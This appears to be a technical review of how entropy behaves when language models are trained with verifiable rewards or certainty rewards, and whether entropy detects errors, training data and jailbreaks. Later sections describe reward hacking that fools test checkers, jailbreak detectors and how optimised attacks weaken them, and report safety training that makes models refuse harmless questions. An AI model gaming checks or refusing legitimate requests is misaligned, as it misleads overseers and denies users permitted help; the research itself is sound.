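Entropy can also change because of a training setting unrelated to whether answers are right. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses. To keep the model from changing too much, it divides each token's current probability by the probability the token had when the model wrote the batch. GRPO stops raising the probability of a token in a successful response once this ratio passes 1.2, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a failed response once the ratio drops below 0.8.

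Both limits mostly affect rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1, but a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore mainly keeps rare tokens from becoming common, which holds entropy down, while the lower limit mainly keeps them from disappearing, which holds entropy up. Clip-higher raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that the probability of rare tokens can increase more.

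Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of clipping by giving out rewards at random. Random rewards favour no token, so without clipping the expected change in entropy is about zero. With the standard clipping limits, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, because the upper limit lowered it more than the lower limit raised it. In a comparison that used real rewards and changed only the clipping in a single update of Qwen2.5-3B, the upper limit's effect was two to three times as large as the lower limit's.

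The effect depends on one token already being much more likely than the others at most positions. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training, and at 92% of positions after 360 steps of RLVR. When Park and colleagues started from random weights, the distributions were nearly uniform and entropy stayed roughly constant.

Clipping is only part of the cause. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a single update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and the clipping limits never applied. Entropy still fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, with a sharp drop in the first 50 steps. Park and colleagues found that removing the upper limit made entropy rise under random rewards, but entropy still fell under real rewards.

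Xu and colleagues' remedy does not use clipping. It estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescales the two groups of updates so that their estimated effects cancel. For example, if the decreases add up to three times the increases, it multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1.5 and the entropy-lowering updates by 0.5. They report that it had the most stable entropy and the best results of the methods they compared on six maths benchmarks.

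Jin and colleagues found that with more updates per batch, entropy fell faster under the standard limits and rose faster under clip-higher. Entropy fell further when the training problems were less varied, but a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000. Two runs can therefore have very different entropy curves even if neither model learned more than the other.

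### Does the model lose solutions?

The main evidence of harm comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on maths. It made similar comparisons on coding and visual reasoning, where the starting models were mostly instruction-tuned. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. During training, pass@1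 rose while pass@256 fell.

Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. In an invented example, a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 60% and lowers B to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 30%, but the chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 2.5%, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 51%.

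The loss can also be hard to reverse, because the model learns nothing from a training step in which every attempt fails. With eight attempts per step, the base model would have solved B at least once in about 15% of steps, but the trained model would do so in fewer than 0.1%.

A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the final answer to a maths problem, so Yue and colleagues checked whether guessing explained their result by reading the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so guessing explains little of the result there. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6, but that is too few problems to conclude much.

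Yue and colleagues' main comparison counted solved problems but didn't vary entropy. Park and colleagues varied entropy by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of clipping limits. Runs with higher entropy had higher pass@32, but average accuracy had no clear relationship with entropy. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the upper limit raised pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5% across four maths benchmarks, with most of the gain coming from the competition problems, and left average accuracy at 38%. These figures are averages of three runs, which varied by 2 to 3 points.

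Jin and colleagues' results fit this pattern loosely. During training, entropy correlated positively with pass@64 on all five of their maths benchmarks, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.59. Its correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on coding problems to 0.63 on following instructions. Entropy is therefore nearly useless as a guide to whether a single answer will be right, and somewhat better as a guide to how many problems the model can still solve with repeated attempts.

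Later work suggests that the narrowing is often small and that developers can avoid it. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Ordinary RLVR lowered their pass@256 by only 0.5 points on average. They then tried a curriculum aimed at problems from which a model learns nothing under RLVR. They sampled up to 256 attempts at each problem to find those that the model solved rarely or never, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them. They then applied ordinary RLVR to problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and ran the cycle three times. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models.

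This shows that a small amount of outside help can be enough to extend the range of problems a model can solve. It doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who had already found that learning from a stronger teacher can do this. A developer without a stronger teacher would need another source of correct solutions.

### Which entropy fell?

To tell whether a model has dropped its mistakes or its good alternatives, Yu and colleagues split sequence entropy according to whether the response passes the check. If a model succeeds with probability s, then

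H(response) = H(success or failure) + s H(response given success) + (1 − s) H(response given failure)

The first term measures how unpredictable success is, and the others measure the variety among successful responses and among failed ones. The split is exact because the response determines whether it passes.

In the invented case below, training reduces total entropy by almost the same amount in two runs. Within each group, all responses are equally likely. Entropies are in nats, and rounding affects the last digit.

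| | Before training | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different successful responses | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Different failed responses | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Entropy of success or failure | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Contribution of successful responses | 0.69 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Contribution of failed responses | 1.39 | 0.28 | 1.15 |
| Total entropy | 2.77 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

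Total entropy can't distinguish Run A, which made the model much more reliable and kept all four solutions, from Run B, which lost three solutions and gained no accuracy.

Yu and colleagues further divide the responses that reach the right answer. They separate valid from invalid reasoning, then distinguish valid responses that use different strategies from those that express the same strategy in different words. Losing a strategy matters more than losing a phrasing. To count strategies, they take the exponential of the entropy of the distribution over strategies, which gives 4 for four equally common strategies and a smaller number if one of the four dominates. They then report what share of the base model's count remains after training.

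They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 maths problems with six RLVR methods. The table gives results for five of the methods, with the 3B model first in each cell. DAPO, EP-GRPO and GTPO are variants of GRPO. DAPO includes clip-higher, and the other two use entropy to adjust the updates. MATH500 is a benchmark of 500 maths problems.

| Method | MATH500, one attempt | MATH500, pass@64 | Strategies kept |
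| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 48.6% / 36.0% | 92.8% / 94.8% | 100% / 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% / 71.8% | 93.0% / 93.0% | 94.2% / 89.6% |
| DAPO | 64.4% / 77.2% | 91.2% / 92.6% | 91.1% / 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% / 68.6% | 93.6% / 94.0% | 94.8% / 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% / 73.2% | 93.2% / 94.8% | 99.9% / 96.2% |
| GTPO | 61.0% / 71.0% | 85.6% / 89.6% | 83.7% / 85.9% |

GTPO drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. This did almost no harm to single-attempt accuracy, which still reached 61% and 71%, well above the base models and within 3 points of GRPO. But GTPO also had the lowest pass@64 and kept the fewest strategies at both sizes, so near-zero entropy did do harm here that single-attempt accuracy doesn't measure.

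Every method lost some variety among correct solutions, though EP-GRPO on the smaller model lost almost none. Methods that kept more strategies also tended to have higher pass@64, but this comparison covers only five or six methods at each model size. Each run used a single random seed, and a model judged whether the reasoning was valid, so small differences between methods mean little.

Failed responses also had higher token entropy than successful ones to the same questions at all 12 checkpoints compared, and the difference was statistically clear in all but the two GTPO models. Token entropy therefore still carries some information about errors after RLVR, but perhaps not once training has removed nearly all the entropy. Jin and colleagues likewise found that deeper entropy collapse went with more overconfidence.

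### Detecting which problems a model trained on

Similar answers to a problem are evidence that it was in the RLVR training data, because a model's answers tend to become more alike on problems it practised than on others. This evidence is useful because many developers don't publish their RLVR data, and a model that has trained on a benchmark's questions will score too well on it.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, first compared answers to practised and new problems from a model they had trained themselves. They grouped the answers to each problem by the algebraic and logical steps that recurred in them. The answers fell into at most two groups for 45% of the practised problems and 22% of the new ones.

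Their detector needs only the text of the answers. It samples 32 responses to a problem and counts the character edits separating each response from the one most similar to it, relative to their length. It then averages the ten smallest distances, and a low average suggests that the model trained on the problem. Across eight models, its AUROC averaged 0.70. Perplexity scored 0.60, and a method that compares the token entropies of a model's first answer with those of its critique of that answer scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. The similarity between whole answers evidently contains information that these token-level measures don't capture.

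Rewording the problems barely changed the detector's AUROC, which fell from 0.72 to 0.71 on the model tested. The detector also worked on a model trained on another model's answers instead of with RLVR, with an AUROC of 0.76. On a model trained on both maths and code, its AUROC was higher for maths (0.80) than for code (0.69).

Some of these figures may be too high. For the four publicly released models, the new problems came largely from difficult competition sets, and a model's answers may vary more on hard problems whether or not it has seen them. For the other four models, which had controlled training data and specially constructed new problems, the average AUROC was 0.68. A test with an AUROC around 0.7 is too weak to settle whether a model trained on one question. It is more useful for comparing a whole benchmark with new problems of the same kind and difficulty.

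### What can a safety team infer from an entropy curve?

Entropy close to zero is good evidence that the model has little exploration left. Repeated samples will reveal less about its uncertainty, and further training will rarely find anything new. But the entropy curve doesn't show whether the fall removed errors or correct solutions.

High or stable entropy doesn't show that training is going well either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of RLVR runs, describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high but accuracy rose and fell erratically. In some other runs, low entropy accompanied useful improvement, and the account recommends reading entropy together with validation results. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-7B trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500 within 400 steps. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the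 share containing a final answer in the required format dropped from 95% to 1%. Response length and the share of properly formatted answers identify that failure directly, whereas a change in entropy would still need explaining.

A model hacks its reward when it satisfies the checker without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. None of the experiments above tested whether entropy gives warning of reward hacking, and the covariance formula is a reason to doubt that entropy alone could. The reward enters the formula only through the advantage, and a response that fools the checker has the same advantage as one that solves the problem.

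Suppose a model uses a trick in 1% of its responses, and training raises that to 50% and then to 99%. The entropy of the choice between the trick and an honest attempt rises from 0.06 nats to 0.69, then falls back to 0.06. A temporary rise might be worth investigating, but learning to use a rare correct method would produce the same curve. If the trick was already common when training began, entropy would fall, as it does in an ordinary run.

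Yu and colleagues' split covers such cases because it separates accepted responses with valid reasoning from those without it, but a judge must read the reasoning first. A team looking for reward hacking would therefore have to inspect successful responses as well as failed ones, and could use a change in entropy to decide which checkpoints to inspect first.

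## What happens when a model is rewarded for low entropy?

Rewarding a language model for low entropy usually makes it more accurate for a few dozen training steps and then less accurate, sometimes until it can't solve any problems. Its entropy falls throughout. Entropy also falls in ordinary RLVR, but only as a side effect of rewarding correct answers.

Rewarding low entropy is attractive because it needs no answer key. RLVR works only where an automatic check exists, and reference solutions and test suites take a lot of work to write. If a model's confident answers tend to be right, its certainty might replace the check.

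### Certainty as a reward

Two methods published in May 2025 keep the GRPO algorithm and change only the reward. RENT, from Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, uses the negative of the average token entropy. For a response y of T tokens, where p_t is the model's distribution at step t, the reward is

R(y) = −(1/T) Σ H(p_t)

Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses self-certainty, the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution U over the vocabulary V and the model's distribution:

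SC(y) = (1/T) Σ KL(U||p_t) = −(1/(T|V|)) Σ_t Σ_v ln(|V| p_t(v))

Both rewards are lowest when all tokens are equally likely. But entropy weights each token by its probability, while self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so self-certainty depends heavily on how small the low probabilities are. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39 nats and the self-certainty is 0.93. If the top token stays at 0.9 but the other two change to 0.099 and 0.001, the entropy falls only to 0.33, while the self-certainty rises to 2.01.

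The covariance formula for RLVR shows why entropy falls under such rewards. Suppose an update raises each option's logit in proportion to its log-probability, so that Δz = η ln p. Then

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, η ln p) = −η Var(ln p)

which is negative unless all the options are equally likely. Under RLVR the sign depended on which answers were right, but correctness doesn't appear here at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that rewarding token entropy or self-certainty also pushes entropy down.

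A model can also be rewarded for low semantic entropy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) describes EMPO, a method that rewards each response with the share of samples that have the same meaning. The average reward is highest when all the samples have the same meaning and semantic entropy is therefore zero.

### When can this work?

He et al. conclude that all these methods sharpen the distribution the model started with. Sharpening helps only if the right answer already has a reasonable probability and the model's more certain answers are more often right.

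Suppose a model splits its answers 60/40 between two options on each of ten questions, and the likelier option is right on seven questions and the other on three. A single sampled answer is right 54% of the time. Rewarding low entropy can raise this to 70% by making the model always choose the likelier option, the same accuracy as a majority vote over many samples from the original model. If the likelier option is right on only three questions and the other on seven, the same training lowers accuracy from 46% to 30%. The training can't help if the model never produces the right answer.

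Token-level entropy can also be low for reasons unrelated to the final answer, which complicates using it as a reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence in the last few tokens correlated best with accuracy, while confidence in early tokens correlated little with it. Their reward formula still averages over the whole response.

### How much of the gain is better reasoning?

The early gains are real. The table compares the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when trained with RENT and when rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. AMC consists of maths competition problems, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions.

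| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward only | RENT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |
| Average | 50.2% | 52.8% | 57.7% |

Random rewards also reached an average of 52.8%, so about a third of RENT's gain did not require any information about certainty. RENT trained on the test questions, without their answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. The large gain on AIME amounts to about five of its 30 problems.

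Intuitor did nearly as well as RLVR on maths without using any correct answers. Training with Intuitor on 7,500 maths problems raised the base model Qwen2.5-3B from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500, compared with 63.6% under RLVR. The model also improved on programming, which the training did not cover, rising from 9.3% to 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, while the RLVR model fell to 8.5%.

But a model can score higher without reasoning better. *No Free Lunch* sorts the answers from a Qwen2.5-3B run on MATH500 by whether they were correct and whether they were in the required format.

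| Training step | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

By step 20 the model had 28 more right answers in the correct format but two fewer right answers overall, so the improvement was all formatting. By step 40 it was losing right answers as well. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261. The totals for right and wrong answers appear to have swapped places.)

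Some of the accuracy gains from rewarding low entropy come from finishing within a length limit. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, limited responses to about 4,000 tokens and compared a penalty on total token entropy with a plain penalty on length. Qwen3-8B's average over six maths benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 60.7% with the entropy penalty and to 63.1% with the length penalty, which does not measure certainty. The share of its responses to AIME 2024 problems that hit the limit fell from 98% before training to 47% at the best point of the length-penalty run. On AIME 2026, the model before this training scored 9.2% with the 4,000-token limit and 63.3% with a limit of 32,000, so it already had much of the ability that training appeared to add.

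The effect also depends on the starting model. *No Free Lunch* averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture on self-certainty. Mixtures that started with an entropy of 0.49 nats or more improved substantially, while those at 0.44 or less barely improved. The paper suggests that high-entropy models gain more because they have hesitation that training can reduce. But mixing in the tuned model also improves formatting, so the experiment doesn't isolate entropy. Prabhudesai and colleagues did get gains from instruction-tuned models, so low starting entropy doesn't rule out improvement.

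### The collapse

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They tried four rewards: token entropy, self-certainty, the average log-probability of the sampled tokens, and the gap between the two most likely tokens. The table compares these runs with ordinary RLVR after 100 steps. Entropy here is the average surprise of the sampled tokens.

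| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards | Ordinary RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy in nats | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

With the token-entropy reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% at step 30 and fell to 13.9% by step 160. With self-certainty, it peaked at about 15% and fell to 9.3% by step 200. Accuracy with ordinary RLVR was 15.4% at step 100. Certainty rewards also shortened the outputs of larger models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and lowered their entropy, though less uniformly in the 4-billion-parameter model.

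Training runs on maths can fail completely. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intuitor raised Qwen3-1.7B's self-certainty from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 73.4% to zero. A run with Llama 3.2 3B also ended at zero. In another of the paper's comparisons, Intuitor's accuracy fell less, from a peak of 69.7% to 62.7% at the end of the run.

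Lu and colleagues use a small model to show how early success can lead to collapse. The model has three kinds of response: uncertain and wrong, with a starting probability of 80%; fairly certain and right, with 19%; and very certain and wrong, with 1%. Training multiplies their weights by 1, exp(θ) and exp(2θ) respectively, where θ grows as training continues. The last column, calculated from their example, gives the AUROC of low self-certainty as an error detector.

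| θ | Right | Very certain but wrong | Average self-certainty | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19% | 1% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 2.19 | 52% | 24% | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25% | 73% | 2.10 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 4% | 95% | 3.21 | 0.00 |

Before training, self-certainty in this example separates right responses from wrong ones almost perfectly, because the very certain wrong response is so rare. Training on self-certainty then makes that response common. The example is simple, and real models may not follow the same curve, but it shows that a high AUROC before training doesn't make a signal safe to optimise.

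### How can certainty rise without better answers?

Each training step favours the responses that were more certain than the others in their group. If all the responses are wrong, the most certain one still gets a positive advantage. Under RLVR, the model would have learned nothing from such a group.

A model can lower its average entropy by leaving out the steps where it is uncertain. Suppose a response has 900 predictable tokens with an entropy of 0.1 nats each, and 100 tokens in which the model considers an alternative or checks its work, with an entropy of 1.5 nats each. The average is 0.24 nats. Dropping those 100 tokens lowers it to 0.10 nats, whether or not the checks were useful.

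Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" often appear at these uncertain points. In *No Free Lunch*, their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's answers fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps of self-certainty training. Early in training, this drop can help a rambling model finish its answer. Later, the model sticks with its first idea even when it's wrong.

Repetition also lowers average entropy, since text that copies an earlier passage is easy to predict. Adding 1,000 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats each to the original response lowers its average from 0.24 to about 0.13 nats without changing the answer. Giving a stock refusal would be another easy way to get low entropy.

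Lu and colleagues give an example of repetition from a problem about the proper divisors of 284. Intuitor's best checkpoint answered correctly. The final checkpoint calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list of divisors. It repeatedly checked the incomplete list and got 78 instead of 220 for the first sum. Its response was longer than the best checkpoint's (3,641 tokens versus 2,691) and had higher self-certainty (101.6 versus 93.7).

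Cutting and padding both raise the average, so collapse can make responses either shorter or longer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues report that three of their four rewards eventually produced responses of about 8,000 tokens, close to the maximum length, with almost no entropy. These runs appear to use the same settings as those with responses of about 1,000 tokens at step 100, and the researchers don't explain when or why the length reversed. Penalising total entropy instead of the average removes the incentive to pad, because extra tokens can never lower the total. But it strengthens the incentive to cut, and the runs by Zhang, Cheng and Chu still collapsed. Stronger starting models generally collapsed later.

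### Do the proposed repairs work?

RENT and Intuitor already weight rewards relative to the group, which keeps a single extreme score from dominating. Lu and colleagues prove that with G responses per group, no advantage can exceed (G − 1)/√G, or 2.47 for eight responses. This bound limits the size of an update but not its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives full-sized advantages to responses with nearly identical certainty, so training keeps reinforcing differences that may be noise.

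A KL penalty helped little in the code experiments. It raised final accuracy from 13.9% to 14.2% with the log-probability reward and lowered it from 13.9% to 12.7% with the token-entropy reward. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.2 didn't prevent collapse under any of the rewards.

Stopping training early keeps the initial gain, but finding the peak normally requires a set of problems with known answers. The peak came at about step 20 in *No Free Lunch* and between steps 30 and 50 in the code experiments. Shrinking responses are a partial warning sign that doesn't require labels, but ordinary RLVR also shortened responses.

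Jin, Zhao and colleagues also tried switching from certainty rewards to RLVR partway through training. After 50 steps on self-certainty, 40 steps of RLVR brought accuracy to 15.1%, about the same as RLVR from the start. After 105 steps on self-certainty, the same 40 steps of RLVR brought it to only 12.0%. An early switch can save some test writing, but it didn't produce a better model than RLVR from the start.

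He and colleagues recommend small, specialised datasets, on which their maths models avoided collapse even when all their initial preferences were wrong. This result didn't fully carry over to code. When Jin, Zhao and colleagues trained on just 279 problems, collapse came later, but accuracy under self-certainty still fell from 16% to 10%.

The most successful fix so far is Lu and colleagues' Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), in which high average certainty is not enough to earn a reward. SIF ranks each response's tokens from most to least certain and averages the certainty in ten windows along that ranking. A response beats another if it is more certain in at least eight of the ten windows. It earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible responses, and 0 otherwise. SIF ignores responses under 550 tokens, which blocks the simplest form of shortening, and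 skips groups in which every response has the same reward.

The table gives average accuracy on 12 maths and science benchmarks. SIF's figures come from the end of training, while Intuitor's and RLVR's come from their best checkpoints, which favours those two methods.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | SIF | RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
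| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

Simpler changes helped much less. Randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of Intuitor's training responses left final MATH accuracy at 0%, 3% and 15%. When only the two most certain responses in each group were rewarded, accuracy peaked at 75.9% but ended at 6.1%. This suggests that SIF helps because of which responses it selects, not merely because it trains on fewer of them.

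SIF may still only postpone the decline. The runs lasted 115 steps, and accuracy on one model's training problems fell from 75.2% in the middle of training to 71.1% at the end. The models were also small. All the methods shared most of their training settings, so a tuned RLVR run might have beaten SIF on the Qwen models too.

### Does entropy still detect errors afterwards?

Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested this by sampling eight programs per problem from models at step 105 and comparing the certainty of right and wrong programs. They measured the separation with the rank-biserial correlation, which equals twice the AUROC minus one, so zero means certainty predicts correctness no better than chance. Certainty separated right from wrong programs less well in every model trained on certainty than in the model trained with RLVR. It had risen for both kinds of program, and the two distributions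 overlapped more.

Switching to a different certainty measure didn't solve the problem. The separation was weaker than in an RLVR model on all four measures, although each certainty-trained model had trained on only one. Because the comparison isn't with the starting model, it doesn't show how much information certainty training destroyed.

Entropy can fall without ruining the ranking. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers to 3,000 questions for five rounds, without any reward. The entropy of its generated answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats, but its AUROC on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely moved, from 0.711 to 0.704. However, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, which is where confidence matters most.

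Imitating its own answers gives a model no systematic reason to prefer the more certain ones. If the training answers are exact samples from the model's distribution, the expected update is zero:

Σ p(y) ∇ ln p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

Sumit and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to two departures from this ideal: training on each answer twice and excluding unlikely tokens during sampling. When they removed both, entropy stayed flat in the one run they tried. A reward r(y) for certainty changes the expected update to Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ ln p(y), which generally isn't zero and favours answers the model is more certain of.

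They could also undo most of the overconfidence without labels by choosing a temperature that returned the model's average entropy to its calibrated starting level. But changing the temperature can't in general repair the ranking of answers, which got worse in the code experiments. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) proposes supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning to restore calibration. If that fine-tuning needs reference answers, it brings back the need for labels that certainty rewards were meant to avoid.

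A team that wants to use entropy as a warning should therefore keep entropy and closely related measures out of the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

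## Does entropy reveal harmful requests and jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce something it was trained to refuse. When a jailbreak works on a model with strong safety training, the response often has higher entropy than a refusal or an ordinary answer. High entropy can therefore be a warning sign, but the pattern reverses in some models, and harmless prompts that are unusual or sound dangerous can cause false alarms.

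### Refusals have low entropy

In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four instruction-tuned models and compared the average token entropy of safe and harmful responses.

| Model | Safe responses | Harmful responses | Largest gap between detection and false-alarm rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 57 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 30 points |
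| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 53 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 48 points |

The last column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it is the largest gap that any single entropy threshold can achieve between the share of harmful responses it flags and the share of safe ones. A threshold that caught 80% of Llama 3.1 8B's harmful responses would also flag at least 23% of its safe ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, the minimum is about half.

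Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training. It repeats a small set of refusals many times, so models concentrate their probability on a few phrases. Refusal phrases such as "I cannot" had the lowest entropy, and openings such as "Sure" and "Certainly" had the highest. The researchers conclude that models can detect when they should refuse.

A simpler explanation is that refusals are formulaic, while other text, such as a story or a set of instructions, has many acceptable next words whether or not it is harmful. The study compared harmful responses only with safe responses to the same kind of attack, not with helpful answers to ordinary questions. It therefore shows that entropy can help distinguish refusals from compliance, but not that it can distinguish harmful compliance from harmless compliance, which a monitor also has to do.

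### Turning the gap into a reward

Shen and colleagues then used the gap to train the models. They sampled four responses to each of about 15,000 unlabelled prompts from a safety dataset and, as in RENT, rewarded each response with the negative of its average token entropy. If three refusals have an entropy of 0.5 and one harmful response has 1.1, GRPO gives each refusal an advantage of 0.58 and the harmful response −1.73. But if all four responses are harmful, training reinforces the one with the lowest entropy.

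The table shows how often the models resisted 20 kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful requests. Unlike DPO, the entropy reward needs no preference data.

| Model | Before training | DPO | Entropy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.3% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.6% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 96.0% | 99.9% |

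Rewarding high entropy instead lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate to 72.1%, while random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%. The direction of the reward therefore matters. The defence was weaker when attackers optimised their prompts against the trained model. Under one such attack, the Qwen models withstood only 71% to 89% of attempts, although the paper's abstract gives 89% as the minimum.

A model that refused every request would score 100% on this test. Scores on maths, coding and general reasoning mostly held up, but those benchmarks contain few questions that sound dangerous, and Shen and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They acknowledge that longer training makes the models refuse harmless questions, which is why they stopped after 30 steps. One example they present as a success is a refusal to explain, for a sociology paper, how bribery in university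 admissions works, though a real sociologist could ask the same question. Rewarding low entropy eventually damaged models trained on maths and code, and here a stock refusal is an especially easy way to earn the reward.

### Reading the first few tokens

A detector can also leave the model alone and measure its output. SENTRY, from Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, needs only the first ten tokens of a response. Its score is

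S = Σ w_i (−ln p_i)

where p_i is the probability of the i-th token and the weights w_i sum to one. A token gets more weight if removing it changes the meaning of the sentence more. If three tokens have surprises of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 and weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 0.64, compared with an unweighted average of 0.40. Strictly, this is the surprise of the chosen tokens and not the entropy of the distributions they came from, though the two usually rise together.

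The researchers tested eight models on 50 harmless prompts, 50 openly harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks. The table gives average scores for five of the models. Recall is the share of successful attacks that SENTRY caught, and precision is the share of its warnings that were right.

| Model | Harmless | Openly harmful | Jailbreak | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% | 72% |
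| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 98% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 77% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 68% | 82% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 33% | 70% |

Unweighted surprise had the same recall on Llama 3 8B but a precision of only 53%, so the weighting mainly reduced false alarms.

Openly harmful requests scored about as low on entropy as harmless ones. This matters little when the model refuses them, as Llama 3 8B always did. But without any jailbreak, Mistral answered 62% of them and the DeepSeek model 94%, with little sign of uncertainty. These rates come from a search for refusal phrases, which may have missed some refusals.

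The high scores for jailbreaks may also have little to do with harm. For each model, Rubenbauer and colleagues put every harmful request inside the same long, strangely formatted text. They didn't put harmless requests inside it, so the strange text alone might explain the rise. The DeepSeek scores support this explanation. Their 25th and 75th percentiles were both 0.81, so at least half the prompts got practically the same score even though the requests differed.

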